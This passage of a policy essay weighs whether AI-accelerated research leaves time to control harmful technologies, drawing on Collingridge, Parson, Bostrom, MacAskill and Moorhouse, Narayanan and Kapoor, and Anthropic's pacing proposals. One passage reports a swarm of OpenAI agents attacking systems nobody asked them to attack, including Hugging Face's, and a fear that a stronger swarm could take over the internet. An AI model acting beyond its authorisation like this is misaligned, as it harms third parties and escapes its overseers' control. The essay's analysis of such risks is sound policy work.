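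Parson attributes the record to strong controls that made up for limited knowledge. Engineers added several layers of protection so that one failure would not lead to the next. The risk was concentrated in a few plants with competent operators, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle. The same approach worked in aviation, where staff carefully track small failures that hurt nobody. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) report in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure in 1959. In recent years the odds in the United States and the European Union have been about 1 in 29 million. They credit safety regulation, though better aircraft must have helped too.

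Collingridge and Parson can both be right about nuclear power because they measure different things. Collingridge objected that a society that chose it by mistake would find the choice expensive to reverse, which can be true even if nuclear power causes few deaths. Its record shows that an inflexible technology can be safe if its operators have made it insensitive to their own errors. But Parson notes that nobody has settled the long-term risks of nuclear waste in countries such as the United States, or the risk that someone will divert nuclear material to weapons.

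Learning from error also has a limit in large infrastructure. Control-room operators improvise and learn from mistakes, as the STEPS Centre's *When ignorance does more than you think* describes, but they avoid mistakes that would test whether the system survives, such as letting a reactor melt down.

Parson is least confident about dangers from research itself. His examples are the recombinant DNA experiments of the 1970s, the experiments that made lethal influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals, and the particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth. Funders could control this work easily because the researchers were a small community that depended on public money. In the DNA and collider cases, experts assessed the risk, the research went ahead and nothing terrible happened. The influenza work was still under an American funding moratorium when he wrote.

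He warns that the good outcomes may have been luck. If the experts knew too little to judge the danger, their assessment was closer to a formality. Two safe outcomes are also weak evidence, since both projects would have ended safely 64 per cent of the time even if each had carried a one in five chance of disaster. The record is weaker still for a danger that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

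### New mechanisms and new technologies

Parson's most useful finding is that nearly all the most contentious environmental problems of the previous half century began when scientists learned that something people thought harmless did damage in a way nobody had known about. In the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that chlorine from the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. The gases had been around for decades. In the 1990s Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the chemicals Rachel Carson had condemned thirty years earlier could also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations.

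Parson therefore expects a new mechanism of harm to predict trouble better than a new technology does. When the mechanism is new, scientists have honest doubts about it, firms with money at stake exaggerate those doubts, and regulators may lack the legal powers they need. Climate change is an exception, since scientists had known the basic mechanism for more than a century. Parson did not count cases or test the claim statistically. He chose the examples himself, and he says his types overlap and leave some issues out.

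If the claim holds, a faster flow of inventions need not overwhelm regulators. If a laboratory uses AI to design a thousand new solvents, all of them may poison the liver in the usual way, and toxicologists know how to test for that. The danger would come from a product that does harm in a way nobody tests for.

The other two types that went badly have little to do with chemistry. Smartphones cause road accidents because of what drivers do with them, and no study of the phone alone would have shown this. A loosely defined technology is hard to debate or regulate because its name covers many different things. People argue for or against "nanotechnology" as if it were one thing, and legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research wrote rules so clumsy that scientists could easily work around them.

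### Triggers agreed in advance

AI policy has its own version of the dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large team of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for a group of governments, calls it the evidence dilemma. If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a danger may arrive before they have prepared. The report gives the example of student cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of the arrival of capable chatbots.

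One answer is a conditional commitment, a restriction that people agree on in advance and that takes effect if specified evidence appears. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its AI system can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the system until it has working safeguards. People can agree on such a commitment without predicting whether the evidence will appear, and before anyone has much to lose.

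Such an agreement shortens the response time. Suppose that institutions in the window model spend four of their six years deciding what to do and two enforcing the decision. If they decide beforehand, the response takes two years. If hazard research warns people in advance and everything else runs ten times faster, the window is two years long, so the response arrives just in time instead of four years late. If harm shows only in use and build-out is three times faster, the trigger does not help, because the technology becomes entrenched before any evidence can set it off.

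A trigger can fail because it is written for the wrong evidence. Before the 1970s, nobody would have written one for damage to the ozone layer. Conditional commitments therefore work best for harms with a familiar mechanism. They also depend on honest testing, and the company that would have to stop often runs the tests.

The people bound by a trigger may also rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its systems' abilities. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy therefore makes an explicit exception for competition, one of the obstacles Collingridge had named.

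There can be good reasons to revise a rule. Parson thinks that regulators who act under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten or loosen their controls as they learn, and Collingridge would surely want a mistaken rule to be as correctable as a mistaken technology. But the new exception depends on how far ahead a company's rivals are, which isn't evidence of how dangerous the company's own systems are. A commitment is stronger if someone other than the party it restrains decides whether its conditions apply. Eguiluz and colleagues describe one such arrangement in the European Union's AI Act. Companies can test systems in a "regulatory sandbox" under official supervision, and the authorities can suspend or end a test if serious risks to health, safety or rights appear.

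### Organisms and designs that nobody can recall

Collingridge's remedy suits technologies that people adopt in small steps, if each mistake shows before the next step. Monitoring fails when harm is slow to appear, however small the steps are. Leaded petrol, for example, would have passed monthly checks for decades.

A self-spreading organism is a harder case. Suppose infections with an escaped virus double every five days. If doctors take thirty days to notice, one case has become 64, and after sixty days there are 4,096. In the earlier example, noticing a month late that the hospital's disinfectant causes rashes adds a month of rashes on one ward, whereas each month of delay with the virus multiplies the damage and makes the remedy more expensive. The mistake therefore fails every part of Collingridge's definition except possibly quick discovery.

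A published design fails it too. Once others have copied the recipe for a dangerous substance, taking down the original does not remove the copies, and no amount of money will reverse the decision to publish.

Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's answer to such cases, which is that people should avoid any decision they cannot take incrementally. For a virus, this means working in a sealed laboratory, where each experiment is a small step that researchers can stop, as scientists did when they paused recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. Release is then treated as a different kind of decision. For a design, the advice favours withholding the recipe, because researchers can still publish it later but cannot withdraw it once it is published. Faster research weakens this advice, because if another laboratory with the same AI tools can find the recipe within months, withholding it gains only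 those months.

Refusal also works only when few people have to refuse. When Parson wrote, companies had begun to sell gene-editing kits for about 200 dollars, and enthusiasts expected thousands of hobbyists to design microbes at home. He saw two options for governments. They could intervene earlier, by limiting research likely to produce dangerous abilities and restricting who gets the results, or give up and hope for the best.

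Parson prefers early intervention, with rules that regulators can adjust later, and accepts that this would move some power from elected bodies to technical experts. Those experts would have to judge which research is dangerous before anyone has done it. Collingridge intended his remedy to avoid relying on such forecasts, and he distrusted the experts who would make them.

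## Second view: AI acceleration closes the window

Collingridge's remedy works only if people have time to notice a mistake and correct it before they make the next one. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to take away much of that time. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could soon produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten, while the people and institutions that must respond keep working at roughly their present speed.

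### A century of progress in ten years

The argument begins with the growth of research effort, which for the world's human researchers is about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people it would take to do the same work remotely. The computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and a system of a given ability needs about a tenth as much of it each year, so the two trends together allow 25 times as much AI work every year. That is an increase of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate, which is why they say that AI effort grows more than 500 times faster than human effort.

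Such growth has little effect while AI does a tiny share of research, but that share soon becomes large. Suppose AI systems do the work of 10,000 researchers alongside ten million human ones. If the AI systems' research effort grows 25-fold each year, it matches that of the human researchers in a little over two years. If it grows fivefold each year, this takes a little over four. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI will match the best human researchers within a decade or two.

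Ten times as many researchers make fewer than ten times as many discoveries, because they use up the easy ones first and people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard model of economic growth. They find that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold in ten years, or nearly double every year, to produce a century of progress. Even in their conservative scenario, where companies can no longer scale up the computing used to train AI and AI does not speed up its own improvement, effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

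But research also needs physical resources such as cell cultures, furnaces and patients. Suppose a project takes ten years, six of them thinking and four in the laboratory. If AI cuts the thinking to almost nothing, the project still takes four years, only a 2.5-fold speedup. For a tenfold speedup, the laboratory work would have to fit into one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the growth in research effort they require to 10,000-fold, and their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. This assumes more thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratory time. They give some reasons why it might: AI could design fewer and better experiments, laboratories could run more of them in parallel, and simulations could replace others.

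MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average, so the world could gain a century's worth even if medicine stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced fast enough. This is a good defence of the forecast, but it does little to show that people would lose control of any particular hazard. The time left to control a new solvent depends on how fast chemists can develop it and firms can spread it, however fast mathematics advances. If they are right about where progress will be fastest, the window should shrink most in fields where a dangerous design needs a lot of computing and little laboratory work.

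### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

To illustrate such a decade, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later, in early 1927. In reality, this took more than six years. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

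The danger comes from asymmetric acceleration, in which technology advances faster but people don't read, argue or learn any faster. If everything had happened ten times faster, including thought and conversation, history would have followed the same path on earlier dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare asymmetric acceleration to a century of ordinary technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

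Institutional procedures take time, even in emergencies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Despite efforts to hurry, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on its emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Legislation takes far longer. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act.

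Some of this slowness is a choice, since a government could shorten a notice period. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human thinking and institutional schedules to limit good decisions even when people have excellent AI advisers. They conclude that the usual way institutions learn, by trial and error over human lifetimes, will be too slow. American institutions took thirty years to act fully on Patterson's evidence about lead. If technology had advanced ten times faster, those years would have produced three centuries' worth of inventions.

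MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would struggle to keep up with the decisions such rapid progress forced on them, so they should prepare now. The two do not claim that faster progress would be worse than progress at the ordinary pace. Cures and wealth would also arrive sooner.

### One invention may be enough

Trial and error also works only if people survive their errors. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

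His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

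Bostrom describes four ways this could happen.

| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive weapon | Each side can destroy the other's nuclear forces if it attacks first |
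| Worse global warming | Many people gain from small actions whose damage adds up | Carbon dioxide warms the planet several times more than it really does |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology causes a disaster that nobody intended or foresaw | A physics experiment converts the Earth into a different form of matter |

A nuclear bomb that was easy to make would be the hardest case for Collingridge. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work that might lead to a bomb. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the bomb had been easy to make. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues without explaining his reasons, and explaining them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The first clear evidence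 of a mistake might have been the destruction of a city, and by then nobody could have withdrawn the secret.

The danger depends heavily on how many people can use the weapon. Suppose one person in ten million would set off such a bomb if they could. If only a thousand specialists know how to build one, the chance that any of them would is about one in 10,000. If a billion people can do it, about a hundred would. A contagious disease needs fewer attackers. Bostrom imagines five people with moderate skills who need a year to make a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

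AI could put a weapon that only specialists can make today within reach of other people. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to lower the skill and money needed to engineer a pathogen. They also worry about swarms of insect-sized drones, and calculate that one armed drone for every person on Earth would fit into one large aircraft hangar. They think the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would rise significantly for many years.

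Faster innovation does not change what is in Bostrom's urn, though. If one of the next thousand inventions is a black ball, a society that makes all thousand will draw it at any pace. At ten inventions a year it has up to a century to prepare, and at a hundred a year it has at most ten years. The hypothesis therefore supports the second view only if police, governments and treaties improve more slowly than technology. The speed at which people can develop protection also matters, because Bostrom treats a vulnerability as open from its discovery until someone can stop the damage at a reasonable cost.

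Bostrom calls it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too much on governance to prevent it. The history of nuclear weapons gives Hanson's view some support. Bostrom himself wrote that more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them, and he knew of no terrorist group that did. He thinks this was partly luck, because the bomb happened to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make.

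He gives a better example of how narrow the margin can be. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release about 6 megatons of energy, and no more than 8. They had assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would react, but both did, and the bomb released 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

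Bostrom then asks what the leaders of the wartime project would have done if the first calculation had left a 1 per cent risk of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. They would have wanted to wait, but they feared that Germany was building a bomb, and he thinks they might have gone ahead.

### When success makes change expensive

AI could also make a harmful technology harder to give up, even if people learned of the harm in time. Mabrok (2026) makes this argument about scientific theories in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*. Mabrok observes that most researchers who use AI are solving problems faster within existing frameworks, for example by searching for drugs with existing molecular models. This makes the frameworks more productive, so researchers lose more by leaving them.

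The same could happen to a product. Suppose a firm can choose between two battery designs that perform equally well today. AI has decades of data on the popular design, so it improves that one by 10 per cent a year and the obscure one by 2 per cent. If the popular design proves toxic after one year, the firm loses about 7 per cent of performance by switching. After ten years, it loses more than half. Switching becomes harder even if neither design spreads any faster.

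Mabrok also gives reasons for the opposite conclusion. AI systems learn from records of abandoned ideas as well as successful ones, and they have no career or reputation to protect, so they may be good at matching forgotten methods to present problems. Thomas Reed could have learned about the early trials of alcohol fuel from such a search. Mabrok relies on examples from the history of science and does not measure what AI has done so far. He also does not discuss hazardous products, so applying his argument to them is only an analogy. Still, researchers who want an AI system to find alternatives probably have to ask for them, and firms that already sell the leading design have little reason to ask.

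### Is research speeding up?

All of this depends on research becoming much faster. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had begun in his own field roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This is a company's account of itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, 2026), so it had reasons both to make its systems sound powerful and to avoid frightening investors.

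An outside measurement is stronger evidence. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) in The Straits Times. That is a large effect, but far less than a tenfold speedup. In the earlier model, a twofold speedup would still leave institutions enough time to control a harm that people learn of in advance.

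A twofold speedup could grow, because better AI does better research on AI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that this growth might fade. Suppose AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well, those successors improve performance by only 50%, the next generation by 25%, and so on. Performance would never reach five times its starting level. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance. Based on past gains in software, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even.

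AI research is also unusually easy to speed up, because its experiments are computer programs that researchers can often run in days, without having to grow anything. So a twofold gain there is not evidence of a twofold gain in biology or materials, though CFG suggests that automated research may spread to both fields. The best example of a speedup outside computing is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say would in some ways have taken experimenters millions of researcher-years. But a chemist who knows a protein's shape still has to make a drug that acts on it and test the drug in people.

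### Slowing the source

If AI speeds up innovation in every other field, slowing AI would lengthen the window for control in all of them at once. This would avoid the information problem, because nobody would have to predict which inventions will be dangerous. But it would delay medicines and safety research along with weapons.

Some people who share the diagnosis prefer other remedies. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly recommend preparation, such as designing new institutions early and building AI tools that help people make decisions. Bostrom thinks that stopping technology is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He sees more promise in much stronger policing and global governance, though both have obvious dangers.

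Amodei wants to slow AI without stopping it. He was alarmed by recursive self-improvement and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

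He did not support calls for a pause in 2023, because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. The systems of that period were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger, because current systems show in detail how things go wrong. Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting also depends on the expectation of learning more in the meantime.

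Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, each year of delay means many preventable deaths. He accepts that harm for a limited slowdown but calls a full pause undesirable, partly because of the lost benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

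Rivals are the more immediate obstacle. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the proposal. But Musk expected research to continue at the same pace while companies withheld some results from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* (2026). That would slow the spread of new abilities outside the companies, but the companies could still use them to build the next system.

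Governments were less welcoming. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Romero is a commentator who mocks both men, but the conflict he describes is real. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States can slow down without being overtaken. With a one-year lead, it could lose up to a year before China caught up. But the Chinese government has little reason to join an agreement that depends on keeping China behind.

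Verification would be difficult even if it joined. CFG notes that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. CFG also suggests that serious cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. By then, AI might be as hard to control as Collingridge would have predicted.

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. It also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times reported that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks.

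The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this is far too little. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Anthropic has offered to slow down to 85 when it should stop. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, while the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would add up to 12 to 18 months, much closer to the year or two that Amodei had asked for. Both delays would effectively be shorter if researchers could do other useful work while they waited.

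Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects to the strategy behind the promise, which is for Anthropic to lead the field so that its safety practices will spread. He argues that a company racing to stay ahead makes its competitors race too. Amodei admits the tension and replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for safety.

Anthropic's rule covers only the use of a new model to improve later models. Even a much longer wait would therefore slow research in biology or materials only indirectly, by postponing the next model that researchers in those fields could use.

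## Third view: deployment stays slow, so there is still time

Most harms begin when people use a technology, and people take up new technologies slowly, so some writers doubt that a century's worth of inventions in ten years would close the control window. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly, but over decades.

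### Four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that people often lump together as progress. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through society. Each process has its own speed limits, so a major invention may take decades to change how most people work.

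Electricity is the main precedent for this view. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains from electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing electric power in their old buildings, and much more after rearranging the whole factory around production lines. They had to learn by experiment how to do that and how to hire and train workers for it.

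The spread of AI looks slower when one counts hours of use instead of users. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose them on any given day.

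Diffusion is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a medical records software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop, while AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. A car has to learn on real roads, and its makers can let it drive in more situations only as it proves safe.

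Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should regulate how people use AI and worry less about how fast it improves. They recommend preparing for catastrophes by building resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and relies on a single barrier. They also think AI's social effects are too unpredictable for governments to rely on forecasts, a view close to Collingridge's.

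They have since defended the argument in the guide against the claim that AI will soon improve itself. They reply that the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, in organisations, laws and the need for real-world experience, so a better design would not remove them. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin to improve itself. An August 2026 essay in their list, *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

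Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the spread of AI, but a product that AI helps to invent may spread much faster. Electric power required new factories, whereas leaded petrol worked in the cars people already owned and became entrenched in about fifteen years. A new solvent that works in existing equipment could also spread quickly.

### A new drug from design to wide use

Drug development is a strong case for the third view because most of the work happens outside a computer. The durations below are round figures for an ordinary drug, and real ones vary widely. The last column assumes that AI cuts the design stage to a quarter of its length and changes nothing else.

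| Stage | Usual time (years) | With AI design (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule | 4 | 1 |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1 | 1 |
| Trials in people | 7 | 7 |
| Official review | 1 | 1 |
| *Total to approval* | *13* | *10* |
| Spread to most of the patients who will use it | 5 | 5 |

A fourfold speedup in design shortens the time to approval by less than a quarter. Even if design took no time, approval would still take nine years.

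AI can help with the later stages, for example by finding suitable patients or drafting documents, but it cannot make a patient's illness progress faster. If a drug is meant to prevent heart attacks over three years, its trial has to follow patients for three years. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. Official review could become faster, but it is already short. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it, or six months if the drug has priority.

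Drug trials are compulsory research into hazards, and slow uptake then gives doctors time to find what the trials missed. Suppose a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000. There is about a 74 per cent chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 patients will have it, but once a million people take the drug, about a hundred will. If the side effect appears within weeks, doctors can notice it before most future patients have started the drug.

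But these stages are slow partly because of rules and money. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, and by the end of 2021 more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. This was possible because companies overlapped their trial stages, governments paid for doses before seeing the results, and so many people were catching the virus that trials produced answers in months. A government that feared losing a race could shorten the slow stages of other technologies too, perhaps with less care.

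AI could also increase the number of new drugs without making any of them arrive sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design doubled the success rate, twice as many drugs would reach patients each year, and the same regulators would have to monitor all of them. The regulators might then take longer to respond to problems, even though each drug spread at the usual pace.

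### How much of a speedup gets through

Software developers leave a record of each stage of their work, so researchers can measure how much of a speedup in one stage carries over to the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately.

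The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete whole tasks alone. The table compares average output after adopting all three with what it would have been without them.

| Stage of work | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
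| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, and 0.25 means not easily at all. With human effort fixed, their model gives the gain at the next stage as

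[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where A is the increase in output at the earlier stage, and θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on it. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues found that new apps became more common in three of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them.

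Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised experiment. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging beforehand. They could not see software that companies keep for internal use, and they warn that the numbers may not carry over to other fields. In biology, the later stages involve patients and living cells, so even less of an early speedup might reach the end of the process.

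One of their results is evidence against this view. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, and all three generations together raised them by 30 per cent. Each new generation did more of the later work, so the human bottleneck may shrink as AI takes over more of the reviewing.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) also found a modest overall gain of 3.6 per cent in quarterly code contributions, although AI writes about 29 per cent of the Python functions (short blocks of code) that American developers produce.

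The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms across the economy whether they use AI. The share answering yes to its current question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI within five years. That would be much faster than electrification, but a firm that answers yes may use AI for very little.

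### Thierer's case against early control

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer also thinks societies can cope, but he starts from the opposite premise. He accepts that technology moves faster than law, which scholars call the pacing problem. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he writes that Collingridge's dilemma is largely the same problem, with the implied answer that technologies should be controlled while they are young.

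Thierer thinks this is a poor answer. He writes that scholars who call for "anticipatory governance" rarely explain what they would do, and that the detailed proposals would make innovators ask permission before any harm exists. In his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites, he argues that basing policy on fear of hypothetical worst cases makes innovation less likely.

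The argument is strongest when it applies the information problem to benefits. If nobody can foresee a young technology's harms, nobody can foresee all its uses either. A regulator who had stopped work on lasers in 1960 because they might blind people could not have known that this would also prevent laser eye surgery and barcode scanners. Thierer expects societies to adapt to new technologies and "muddle through", as they have before. He notes that technology also gives governments new tools.

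Thierer's objection applies to people who use the dilemma to justify early bans, but Collingridge himself preferred correctable technologies to such bans. Slow lawmaking is also a different problem from not knowing which harm to prevent, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still lack that knowledge.

The best reply is that a delay is easier to reverse than a lasting harm. A regulator who wrongly delays a good product can approve it a year later, but nobody can recall a persistent poison from the soil. The size of each loss still matters, as in Arrow and Fisher's analysis, because patients who die during the delay never get the benefit.

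The claim that society adapts also leaves out who has to adapt. Americans eventually got rid of leaded petrol, but by then millions of children had breathed the lead without any say. *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* (Dotson, 2015) treats permissionless innovation as a barrier to democratic control of technology.

Thierer is an uneasy ally of Narayanan and Kapoor. The two count on regulation to keep diffusion slow in dangerous fields, citing the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. If governments removed the permission requirements Thierer dislikes, they would also remove some of the delay that makes the third view reassuring.

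### Harms that need only one user

Slow commercial adoption does not protect against a weapon that a state needs to build only once, or a virus that escapes from the first laboratory to make it. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their 2025 essay because the field involves secret capabilities and different pressures. So their argument about diffusion does not cover one of the three fields where faster research causes the most concern.

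Narayanan and Kapoor address deliberate misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI really is normal. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but worries much more about biological attacks and cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about misuse instead depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on what societies do to strengthen the defenders.

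They argue that restricting AI would gain little time. AI has no bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that a nuclear bomb needs, and they estimate that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Enforcing a longer delay would require governments to license models and control what researchers publish.

People who hold this view would rather block the later steps of an attack. Someone who learns from AI how to make a pathogen still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. However, researchers have begun laboratory tests with novices to see how much of that skill AI can supply. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to attempt what an attacker would, to find gaps. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

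The history of computer security gives this view some support. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years and became standard tools for defenders. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Societies could tolerate that period of learning because websites can be restored, whereas deaths in an epidemic are permanent.

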